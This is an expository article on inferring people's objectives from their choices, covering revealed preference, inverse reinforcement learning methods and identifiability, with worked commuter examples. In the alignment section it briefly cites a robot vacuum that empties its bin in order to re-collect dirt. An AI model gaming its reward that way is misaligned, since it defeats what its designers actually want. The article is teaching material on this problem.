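# Inferring people's hidden objectives from their behaviour when no utility function is specified

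## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inferring an objective from behaviour means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Economists have done this with shopping baskets and car purchases, and machine-learning researchers with recordings of drivers and pilots. Psychologists study it as something everyone does routinely when watching other people. In each case the observer sees the actions but not the objective. Researchers write the objective as a utility or reward function, which the person often could not write down themselves.

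A commuter has two ways of getting to work and chooses the one that costs £2 less but takes 10 minutes longer. Suppose that the choice was deliberate, that only money and time matter to the commuter, and that extra travelling time is never welcome. If a minute is worth *v* pounds to the commuter, the extra ten minutes are worth 10*v* pounds, and the choice makes sense only if 10*v* ≤ 2. A minute is therefore worth at most £0.20. We can't infer anything more precise from this choice, because a commuter who valued a minute at nothing, 5p or 19p would have done the same.

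We can define most of the subject's vocabulary with this example. The commuter's *objective* is to minimise the fare plus *v* times the minutes, where *v* is unknown to us. The *policy* is the rule that gives the commuter's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. We have observed it in only one situation. A *loss* is a number that an estimation method minimises. The simplest loss here is 0 if a candidate value of *v* is consistent with the route the commuter took and 1 if it is not. This loss is 0 for every value from zero to £0.20, so minimising it cannot single out one of them. That range is the *identified set*, meaning all the objectives that fit the observed behaviour equally well under the stated assumptions.

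A second choice can shrink the set. If the same commuter turns down another route that is £1 cheaper and 10 minutes slower, a minute must be worth at least £0.10, which narrows the range to between £0.10 and £0.20. But the range depends as much on the assumptions as on the choices. If the slow route runs along a river and the commuter likes the view, a minute could be worth far more than £0.20. If the commuter has never heard of the fast route, choosing the slow one puts no limit on *v*.

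### Choices with consequences

Most decisions affect what a person can do later, and a model of a single choice leaves that out. The usual remedy is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice that economics and machine learning share. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in roughly this form:

$$M = (S, A, p, r, \beta)$$

A person in state *s* (from the set *S*) picks an action *a* (from the set *A*), receives a reward *r(s, a)*, and moves to a new state *s′* with probability *p(s′ | s, a)*. For the commuter, the state might include the time of day, the place and whether the commuter has a season ticket. The transition probabilities *p* would include the chance of a late bus, and the reward would be minus the fare and minus *v* for every minute.

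The last item, β, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It sets the present worth of a reward that arrives *t* steps from now:

$$\beta^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

A reward counts for less the further away it is. With a discount factor β of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

Adding up these discounted rewards gives the value of a policy π from a starting state *s*:

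$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

This is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from following the policy from that state onwards. A fully rational person follows the policy with the highest value. It helps to have a score for single actions too. If *V* is the value of the best policy, the action value is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

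or the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The rational person takes an action with the highest *Q* in every state.

Suppose a weekly pass costs £20 on Monday and saves £5 on each of five working days, starting that day. With a daily discount factor β of 0.9, the savings are worth about £20.48 on Monday morning, so the pass is just worth buying. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth about £16.81, and it is not. (These daily factors are unrealistically low, but the arithmetic works the same way over years.) A commuter who declines the pass might discount the future heavily (β), expect to be at home on Thursday (*p*), or dislike carrying a card (*r*). An outsider sees the same refusal in all three cases, so structural econometricians, who estimate the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour, try to infer β, *r* and *p* together.

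In this model the best policy generally has one action for each state, but in real records people in what looks like the same state do different things. Econometricians explain this by assuming that each person's choice also depends on something they know and the analyst doesn't, such as a sore knee that morning. Some machine learning researchers instead assume that people earn a small bonus for varying their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with the standard assumptions about this hidden information and the size of the bonus, both accounts lead to the same softmax choice model, in which people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so choose better actions more often. Because the two accounts then predict the same choices, no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them.

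### The inverse problem, and the alternative of copying

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for a good policy. In the inverse problem, the analyst has to find the reward function from a log that records states, the actions people took in them and the states that followed, but not the rewards. Kang's examples of people who want to do this include a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health economist trying to work out how doctors trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots.

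A utility function can be unspecified to different degrees. In the commuter example, we did not know *v*, but we assumed that the objective was a weighted sum of money and minutes. Much of the work in this field assumes a similar form and then estimates the weights, though some methods assume less about the objective.

It is easier to use the same log to copy the person's behaviour than to infer their objective. Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, fits a rule that predicts the action from the state. It needs no objective, and no assumption that the person chose well. Rawat and Rust liken it to reduced-form econometrics, which summarises behaviour without inferring the preferences behind it. For our commuter, the copied rule is "take the slow route when it is £2 cheaper and 10 minutes slower". Uncertainty about *v* doesn't affect this rule, since every value in the identified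 set is consistent with it. Imitation is often the better choice as long as future conditions resemble those in the log.

The copied rule does not cover new conditions, such as the saving on the slow route falling from £2 to £1. Someone who knew *v* could still predict the commuter's choice, because the commuter will stay if a minute is worth less than 10p and switch if it is worth more. Our single observed choice is not enough to predict this either, because the identified set runs from zero to 20p. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives this kind of transfer to new settings as a reason to want the reward function and not only a good imitation of the behaviour.

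Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data show almost nothing about what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated the car market under different taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The forecast is only as good as the estimated preferences, but a summary of past behaviour could hardly have produced one.

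An objective can also be used to judge welfare, as "better off" in that result implies. If the city builds a bus lane that takes 10 minutes off the slow route, our commuter gains between nothing and £2 a trip. A copied policy can't be used to value the change, because it contains no measure of what the commuter cares about.

Knowing people's objectives can also help them do better than they do now. If a commuter makes a needless change of bus every morning, an imitator will make it too, but an adviser who knows what the commuter wants can look for a route the commuter has never tried. In chess, where the objective is known, programs trained by playing themselves, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, have overtaken the best human players. The commuter's objective has to be inferred, however, and an analyst who assumes that the commuter never errs will look for some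 reason why the commuter likes the needless change. An adviser who relies on the resulting objective will then recommend that change.

### Where the idea came from

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed what became revealed preference theory in 1938, initially to do without utility. Economists had stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, and Samuelson objected that without the psychology it explained behaviour only in a circular sense. He proposed to start from choices. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the practical goal was to tell from choices alone whether a price change had left a consumer better or worse off. Later economists instead used choices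 to test for a utility function, or to recover one. By 1947, according to the economist Alan Isaac, Samuelson accepted that the two approaches could complement each other.

Control engineers reached the problem separately. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and a system's constraints and asked what criterion would lead to that policy. They solved some simple cases. A year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for "all performance indices for which this control law is optimal", so the answer is a set of objectives. He solved the problem only for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses, where he found an exact test of whether a stable control law is optimal for at least one such loss. Some laws fail the test, so the set of objectives that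 fit a given behaviour can also be empty.

In 1973 Daniel McFadden showed how to estimate preferences from one-off choices that look partly random to the analyst. In 1987 John Rust extended this method to Markov decision processes, so that it could be used to infer the preferences of people who plan ahead. Structural econometrics of this kind is one of the two main sources of the methods used today.

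The other is inverse reinforcement learning. Stuart Russell outlined it in a 1998 abstract, *Learning agents for uncertain environments (extended abstract)*, which cited Rust and the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell had also noticed the problem is ill-posed. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Their central difficulty was what they called degeneracy, the large set of reward functions that make the same policy optimal. They used rules of thumb to pick one, such as preferring a reward function under which the observed policy performs much better than the alternatives. Such a rule produces an answer but adds no evidence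 that the answer is the person's own objective.

Psychologists wanted to explain how ordinary people solve this problem. If a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came, an observer might guess that she forgot something or that she has just finished an errand. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that observers have a rough model of how people plan and use it to infer goals from actions. The observer considers how likely the actions would be under each possible goal and how plausible that goal was beforehand. To test the idea, they showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and compared people's guesses about the figures' goals with the model's. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used inferred goals to predict what a figure would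 do once the obstacles had moved. Predicting behaviour in changed conditions is also the reason for inferring the objectives of commuters and car buyers.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, which has proved hard to write down. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. A designer can easily correct this by making a clean floor the goal, but for many tasks it is unclear what the right reward would look like.

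Asking people about their objectives is an obvious alternative, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several obstacles. People probably cannot state their preferences about broad matters completely, may not have conscious access to them, and may have reason to misstate them where interests conflict. Behaviour is another abundant source of evidence.

A machine that has inferred a person's objective should help the person achieve it rather than adopt it as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a person whose behaviour every morning shows a desire for coffee. A robot that adopted this person's reward function would want coffee for itself. They argue that this is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the *person's* reward and letting it learn what that reward is. They see a harder problem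 in the standard assumption that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants help with the coffee will go out of their way to show the robot where the spare beans are. A robot that relies on the standard assumption would take this detour to the cupboard as something the person enjoys.

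## How do the standard methods turn actions into an objective?

In most of the standard methods, the analyst picks a candidate objective, computes how someone with that objective would act, compares this with the recorded behaviour and adjusts the candidate. The methods differ in how closely people are assumed to follow their objectives, and in how the analyst chooses between objectives that fit the behaviour equally well.

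Many of them write the reward function as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured quantities such as the fare and the journey time:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_K\phi_K(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

The analyst chooses the features φ and wants to find the weights θ. For the commuter, the features are pounds and minutes. If the weight on a pound is −1, the weight on a minute is −*v*.

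### A linear programme for people who never err

Ng and Russell's first algorithm, from 2000, assumes that the person always takes the best action and that the analyst knows both the person's whole policy and the transition probabilities. Rewards depend only on the state, so we can write them as a list *R* with one entry per state. Call the action the person takes in each state *a*₁, and let *P*ₐ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action *a*. The value of carrying on as observed is then

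$$V = R + \beta P_{a_1}V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = (I-\beta P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The reward in the present state is the same whatever the person does next, so *a*₁ is best exactly when it leads, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the resulting condition, which must hold for every other action *a*:

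$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\beta P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

This is one inequality for each state and each rejected action. Suppose a student can spend each afternoon in a café or a library, and always goes to the café. The inequalities then reduce to *R*(café) ≥ *R*(library), and any pair of numbers in that order satisfies them, including two zeros.

To pick one, Ng and Russell maximised a margin, which the tutorial *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes as the gap in quality between the best action and the next best, summed over the states. They also subtracted a penalty on the size of the rewards, on the ground that smaller rewards make for simpler reward functions. Leaving out a constant factor of β, the programme is

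$$\max_R \;\sum_{s}\min_{a\neq a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\beta P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big](s)\;-\;\lambda\sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and to a cap on the size of each reward. Without the cap, doubling all the rewards would double the margin, and there would be no best answer. Everything here is linear or can be made so, which is why an ordinary linear programming solver can do the work.

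For the student, the margin is *R*(café) − *R*(library) in each of two states. With a cap of 1 and a small penalty λ, the solver returns +1 for the café and −1 for the library, but with λ above 2 it returns zero for both. A student who slightly preferred the café would have left the same record as one who couldn't bear the library, so the values +1 and −1 come from the cap and the margin.

Ng and Russell also proposed a version for when the analyst has recorded trajectories but no complete policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as an important first step, but not very practical or efficient. Its successors mostly kept the features and changed how they choose between weights.

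### Matching the features instead of finding the weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the more modest aim of making a machine perform as well as a human expert at tasks such as highway driving. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, so their method does not require a hand-written one.

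For any policy π, add up the discounted features that it produces on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

These totals are the policy's *feature counts*. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature counts, θ·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature counts therefore have equal value whatever the weights are. If a policy's counts lie within ε of the expert's, and the expert's true weights θ* have a length of at most 1, then

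$$|\theta^{*}\cdot\mu(\pi)-\theta^{*}\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|\theta^{*}\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

so the machine does almost exactly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, without anyone having learned what that standard is.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights that give the expert the largest lead over every policy found so far, uses reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that it stops after a limited number of rounds. The number of demonstrations sufficient for their guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features, and with the inverse square of ε.

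Suppose the commuter's fast route costs £5 and takes 30 minutes, the slow one costs £3 and takes 40, and the commuter always takes the slow one. If the algorithm starts from the policy "always fast", the commuter's counts differ from that policy's by −2 pounds and +10 minutes. The weights that give the commuter the biggest lead over that policy point in the same direction, at about −0.20 per pound and +0.98 per minute. The best policy for these weights is to take the slow route, which matches the commuter's behaviour exactly, so the algorithm stops. But the positive weight on minutes implies that the commuter enjoys longer journeys. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward function. The error would start to matter if the slow route were no longer cheaper, because it would still score higher under these weights.

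Different patterns of behaviour can also have the same feature counts. Suppose the commuter takes the slow route on 80% of mornings. No single route produces the right averages, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm chooses between two policies, "always slow" and "always fast", by tossing a weighted coin once at the start. Over a month, their imitator would have an 80% chance of taking the slow route every day and a 20% chance of taking the fast route every day. This matches the commuter's averages exactly, even though the commuter uses both routes within a month and the imitator uses only one.

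### Prior times likelihood

A commuter who varies like this is a problem for any margin-based method. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2010 that such methods require the demonstration to clearly beat every alternative under one reward function. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features always leave out something the person cared about.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir had already replaced the search for a winner with Bayesian inference. Their method combines prior knowledge about the reward function with the evidence of the person's actions, and produces a probability distribution over reward functions:

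$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r)\,\prod_i \pi_r(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The prior, *P*(*r*), is the plausibility of each reward function beforehand, and the likelihood, the product after it, is the probability of the observed actions under that reward function. For the likelihood they used the softmax choice model:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q_r(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q_r(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

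The number σ sets how noisy the choices are. As σ approaches zero, the person always takes the best action, and as it grows, the choices approach pure chance.

For the commuter, we measure rewards in pounds, set σ to £1 and start by treating four possible values of a minute as equally likely.

| Value of a minute | Chance of taking the slow route | Probability after one slow trip | Probability after 8 slow trips and 2 fast |
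|---|---|---|---|
| 0p | 88% | 37% | 43% |
| 10p | 73% | 31% | 49% |
| 20p | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| 30p | 27% | 11% | 0.1% |

If the commuter never erred, one slow trip would rule out 30p. Here 30p keeps an 11% chance, because even someone who valued a minute at 30p would take the slow route on about a quarter of mornings. After ten trips, 30p is very unlikely, but 0p and 10p are still hard to tell apart. A Bayesian method gives the whole distribution, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. An analyst who needs a single reward function can take the most probable one, though this choice depends on the prior. Rawat and Rust point out that Ng and Russell's maximum margin solution is the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Using the maximum margin method therefore amounts to assuming beforehand that most rewards are zero.

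Real problems have far more than four candidate reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the distribution with a random walk that spends more time at more probable candidates. Computing the likelihood of a new candidate requires recalculating the action values *Q*, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

### Maximum causal entropy

The commuter with the weighted coin showed that many policies can share the same feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose between them with a principle from statistical physics, which Edwin Jaynes had set out in 1957: among the distributions that agree with the evidence, take the one with the highest entropy, because it builds in the least structure that the evidence does not call for. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a policy, the relevant quantity is its *causal entropy*, the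 discounted sum of the unpredictability of each action given the state in which the person takes it. With μ_D for the average discounted feature counts in the record, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \beta^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\beta^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]=\mu_D$$

There is no reward function anywhere in this problem. It appears when we solve it. The usual way to handle a constraint is to multiply it by an unknown number, a Lagrange multiplier, and add it to the quantity being maximised. With one multiplier θₖ for each feature, this gives

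$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\beta^t\Big(\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\right]-\theta\cdot\mu_D$$

The term θ·φ now takes the place of a reward, so the multipliers are the reward weights. The other term in the sum is a bonus for unpredictability.

Next we need the policy that maximises this expression for given weights. Take a single decision, where action *a* is worth *Q*(*a*) and the person chooses it with probability *q*(*a*). We want the largest value of

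$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q(a)-\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$$

with probabilities that add up to 1. Let η be the multiplier on that last requirement. Setting the derivative with respect to each *q*(*a*) to zero gives *Q*(*a*) − log *q*(*a*) − 1 − η = 0, so *q*(*a*) is proportional to exp *Q*(*a*). Dividing by the total turns this into the softmax choice model with σ = 1. Putting the probabilities back into the expression shows that the decision as a whole is worth

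$$V=\log\sum_a \exp Q(a)$$

which is slightly more than the value of the best action. Working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, we get the same choice rule everywhere, with action values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')$$

Researchers call this the soft Bellman equation. It has the logarithm where the equation for a perfectly rational person has the value of the best next action.

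The Bayesian method of 2007 also used softmax choices, but it computed action values as if the person would never err in future. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination or go first to a junction, where the path splits in two, and all three routes are equally good. With the 2007 values, the traveller takes the direct route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With the soft values, the junction is worth log 2 more than the direct route, so the traveller heads there two times in three and takes each of the three routes a third of the time. Rawat and Rust count the uneven split under the 2007 values as a bias, since it favours paths with fewer branches even when the total rewards are equal.

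In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the person. When outcomes are uncertain, this makes the modelled person too fond of risk. Causal entropy avoids the problem by counting only the randomness in the person's actions.

### One update of the weights

To find the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess and improves it. The direction of improvement is simple:

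$$\text{gradient}=\mu_D-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\beta^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The algorithm subtracts the feature counts that the current weights predict from the observed counts. If the person collects more of a feature than predicted, the algorithm raises that feature's weight, and if they collect less, it lowers the weight. It stops when the observed and predicted counts match.

In each round, the algorithm finds a policy by solving the soft Bellman equation backwards for the current weights. It then works forwards to compute how often a person following that policy would encounter each feature. Finally, it moves the weights by a small multiple of the gradient.

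We can run one round for the commuter who took the slow route on eight of ten mornings. We keep the weight on a pound at −1 and σ at £1, and guess that *v* is zero.

1. The slow route is worth −3 and the fast one −5, so the softmax formula gives the slow route a probability of 88%.
2. The predicted journey time is 0.88 × 40 + 0.12 × 30, or about 38.8 minutes. The observed average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 38 minutes.
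3. The commuter spends 0.8 minutes less on the road than predicted, so a minute must cost more than we guessed. With a step size of 0.05, *v* rises from zero to about 4p.

At 4p the model predicts the slow route 83% of the time, and the next update raises *v* to 5.6p. The process settles at 6.1p, where the prediction is exactly 80%.

This is a single number, whereas one slow trip by a commuter who never errs left every value from zero to 20p possible. The extra precision comes largely from σ. The same ten mornings would have given 13p if we had set σ to 50p, and they contain no evidence for one setting over the other. Multiplying σ and all the rewards by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so analysts have to fix the scale. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets σ to 1 and measures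 rewards in units of σ.

Textbooks often present feature matching as maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two are equivalent with unlimited data but, in a finite sample, generally only if the outcomes of actions are certain. Ten mornings might happen to include several late buses, so the observed travel times reflect bad luck as well as choices, and feature matching attributes some of that luck to a preference for long journeys. A likelihood that uses only the choices corrects for this but is harder to optimise, because in general it can have misleading local solutions, which feature matching avoids by being convex. They also prove that, when rewards are linear in the features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion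 to the number of demonstrations, when measured along the directions that affect behaviour.

### The same formula from hidden reasons

Rust's 1987 *dynamic discrete choice* model assumes that people are perfectly rational. Taking action *a* in state *s* gives the person a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) plus a shock ε(*a*), which might come from a sore knee or an urgent meeting. The person sees all the shocks and takes the action with the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + ε(*a*). The analyst sees the state and the chosen action but not the shocks.

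To turn this into probabilities, Rust assumed that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. If the total for action *i* has a Gumbel distribution centred on *Q*ᵢ, the probability that it lies below *x* is

$$F_i(x)=\exp\{-e^{-(x-Q_i)}\}$$

Action *k* wins if its total is *x* and all the others are lower. Multiplying these probabilities is easy because the exponents add up. With *S* for the sum of all the exp *Q*ᵢ, we integrate over every possible *x*:

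$$P(k\text{ wins})=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{Q_k}e^{-x}\exp\{-e^{-x}S\}\,dx=\frac{e^{Q_k}}{S}$$

That is the softmax formula again. The winning total averages log *S* plus a constant, which is zero if the shocks average zero. So the soft Bellman equation is the same too. Kang's proof that the two models predict identical choices follows from these two facts.

But Rust's model and the Bayesian method of 2007 differ on why our commuter took the fast route on two mornings. At 6.1p a minute, the slow route was £1.39 better on everything the analyst can see. If Rust's model is right, something the analyst can't see made the fast route worth at least £1.39 more on those mornings, and the commuter was right to take it. If the randomness is error, as in the Bayesian method, the commuter made a mistake and lost £1.39 each time.

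If the city closed the fast route, it would cost the commuter 22p a morning on average under Rust's model, because the commuter could no longer take that route when a meeting was urgent. If the fast trips were mistakes, the closure would instead save the commuter 28p a morning. Anyone who wants to give advice or measure welfare therefore has to choose between the two accounts on grounds other than the recorded choices.

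The entropy bonus in inverse reinforcement learning suggests another account, in which people like to vary their actions for its own sake. Rawat and Rust find this hard to justify in economic terms, since people presumably care about a policy only for what it brings them. They mention a more plausible interpretation by Matějka and McKay, in which studying the options takes effort and the entropy term represents that effort. This interpretation covers one-off decisions, and extending it to sequences would require modelling what people learn along the way. For a robot that only has to learn a task, the choice of interpretation matters little, and the bonus is a convenient way to keep the robot exploring.

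Rust's assumptions are also restrictive. They require the shocks to be independent from one day to the next, but a shock such as a sore knee can last a week. Economists have mostly accepted this because it keeps the formulas short. Even so, the original estimation method has to solve the soft Bellman equation again for every candidate set of weights. Four state variables with 100 levels each give 100 million states, and the number of operations in the standard solution step grows with the cube of the number of states.

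In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the problem repeatedly. Under the softmax model with σ = 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference between the two action values. For the commuter, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which gives the £1.39. An analyst can therefore estimate the choice probabilities directly from the record and, if the reward is linear in the features, solve the remaining equations only once. The resulting weights are less precise because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into them. In 2002 Aguirregabiria and Mira removed most of that disadvantage by repeating the procedure, each time with the probabilities implied by the latest weights.

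### Adversarial methods

Machine-learning researchers faced the same difficulties, and often could not write down the transition probabilities. The classic maximum entropy algorithm needs these probabilities and a list of states short enough to go through one by one. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel removed both requirements with guided cost learning. Their method replaces the hand-picked features with a neural network, estimates the predicted counts from sampled trajectories, and improves the policy only a little before each adjustment of the reward.

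Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in the same year. Where feature matching compares a few averages, GAIL compares how often the demonstrator and the imitator visit every combination of state and action. Two networks do this. One is the imitator's policy π. The other, the *discriminator* *D*, takes a state and an action and outputs the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. Training looks for a solution to

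$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where *H* is the causal entropy of the policy. The discriminator improves by telling the two sources apart, and the policy improves by producing pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that maximum causal entropy and GAIL rest on the same min-max problem. In both, one side looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator look better than the imitator, and the other side closes the gap.

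For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where *d_E* and *d_π* are the discounted frequencies with which the demonstrator and the imitator visit the pair. If a pair makes up 3% of the demonstrator's record and 1% of the imitator's, *D* is 0.75, and the imitator learns to go there more often.

The imitator uses log *D* as a reward function, but log *D* is not a reliable guide to the demonstrator's own reward function. Once the imitation is perfect, *D* equals one half everywhere the demonstrator goes, so log *D* is the same for all those actions. Before that point, it reflects visiting frequencies, which depend on how the environment responds as well as on what the demonstrator wants. A reward learned this way can therefore fail when the environment changes.

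*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, changes the shape of the discriminator to separate the two influences. Its output is

$$D=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f}},\qquad\text{where}\quad f=g(s,a)+\beta h(s')-h(s)$$

The term *g* should hold the reward. The other two terms shape that reward with a potential *h*. They add the discounted potential of the next state and subtract the potential of the current one, which leaves behaviour unchanged. Ideally, *h* absorbs everything specific to the training environment, so the analyst can keep *g* and discard *h*.

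We can see why this might work by looking at the end of training. When the discriminator can no longer tell the two sources apart, *D* is one half, so exp *f* equals π(*a* | *s*) and *f* equals log π(*a* | *s*). In the softmax model with σ = 1, log π(*a* | *s*) is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). If each action has a certain outcome, that is the same as

$$r(s,a)+\beta V(s')-V(s)$$

which has the form of *f*, with the reward in place of *g* and the value function in place of *h*.

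But other splits have the same total, so Fu and colleagues needed further restrictions to prove that training finds this one. They assumed that outcomes are certain and that the reward depends only on the state, and they made *g* depend only on the state too. Under these conditions, *g* equals the true reward plus a constant.

Rawat and Rust describe a test of GAIL and AIRL on a simulated four-legged ant, and call the result dramatic. The ant first learned from demonstrations with an intact body, then lost the use of two legs. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, but with the reward function that AIRL had extracted, the ant could learn a new, crawling gait.

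People are harder than ants in this respect because much of what they care about depends on the action itself. The commuter pays a fare for choosing a route, so the reward depends on more than the state, and a change in *h* can offset a change in *g*. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely satisfy AIRL's conditions. Economists who use it therefore add an assumption. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, for example, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward of a reader who quits to zero.

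### Where the methods stand

Much of the current work tries to combine the economists' likelihood methods with the neural networks of machine learning, using only a fixed log of past decisions. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) point out that, in this setting, GAIL and similar methods determine action values only for states the demonstrator visited. Their estimator trains one network for the action values and another for the expected value of the next state, then calculates the reward by subtracting the discounted next-state value from the action value. It maximises the likelihood of the choices while penalising violations of the soft Bellman equation. It does not need a linear reward function or estimated transition probabilities, but the analyst must still know the reward of one action in each state. Kang and colleagues prove that the training converges to the right answer rather than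 a local optimum if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true values.

Flexible methods have generally lacked valid confidence intervals, so users could not tell how much the estimates might be off by chance. Van der Laan and colleagues provide such intervals for several quantities, including how well a person would do under a different policy and how well they would do if some of their options were removed.

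Rawat and Rust explain that methods that skip the transition probabilities use recorded transitions in place of the person's expectations, and so assume that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. A commuter who thinks the slow bus is late every other day, when it is late once a month, will seem to dislike the slow bus. To predict behaviour in a changed environment, the analyst still needs a model of the new transitions. For example, a log recorded before a bus lane opened contains no journeys along it.

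## How many objectives fit the behaviour of a rational person?

Infinitely many reward functions fit a person's behaviour, even if we know their policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor exactly, and they either plan perfectly or follow the softmax model exactly. More data would solve many of the problems with these methods, but not this one. Given a long enough log, an analyst can learn the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state, and can learn the transition probabilities in the same way. Cao and colleagues treat this estimation as a separate task from finding rewards that would produce the policy.

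### Someone who always takes the best action

In a simple example, a person is always in one of two rooms, each with two buttons. "Stay" keeps the person in the same room, and "move" takes them to the other one. Each press gives a reward of 1 if the person ends up in room 2 and 0 if they end up in room 1. The discount factor β is 0.9. The best policy is to go to room 2 and stay there, which gives a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

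An analyst who knows only the policy could explain it with a reward of zero for everything, because every policy would then be equally good. Any other constant reward works for the same reason.

Rescaling the rewards also leaves the best action in each room unchanged, whether we double them to 0, 2, 2 and 0 or multiply them by a million. We therefore can't tell from a perfectly rational person's choices how strongly the person cares overall, or which of two such people cares more.

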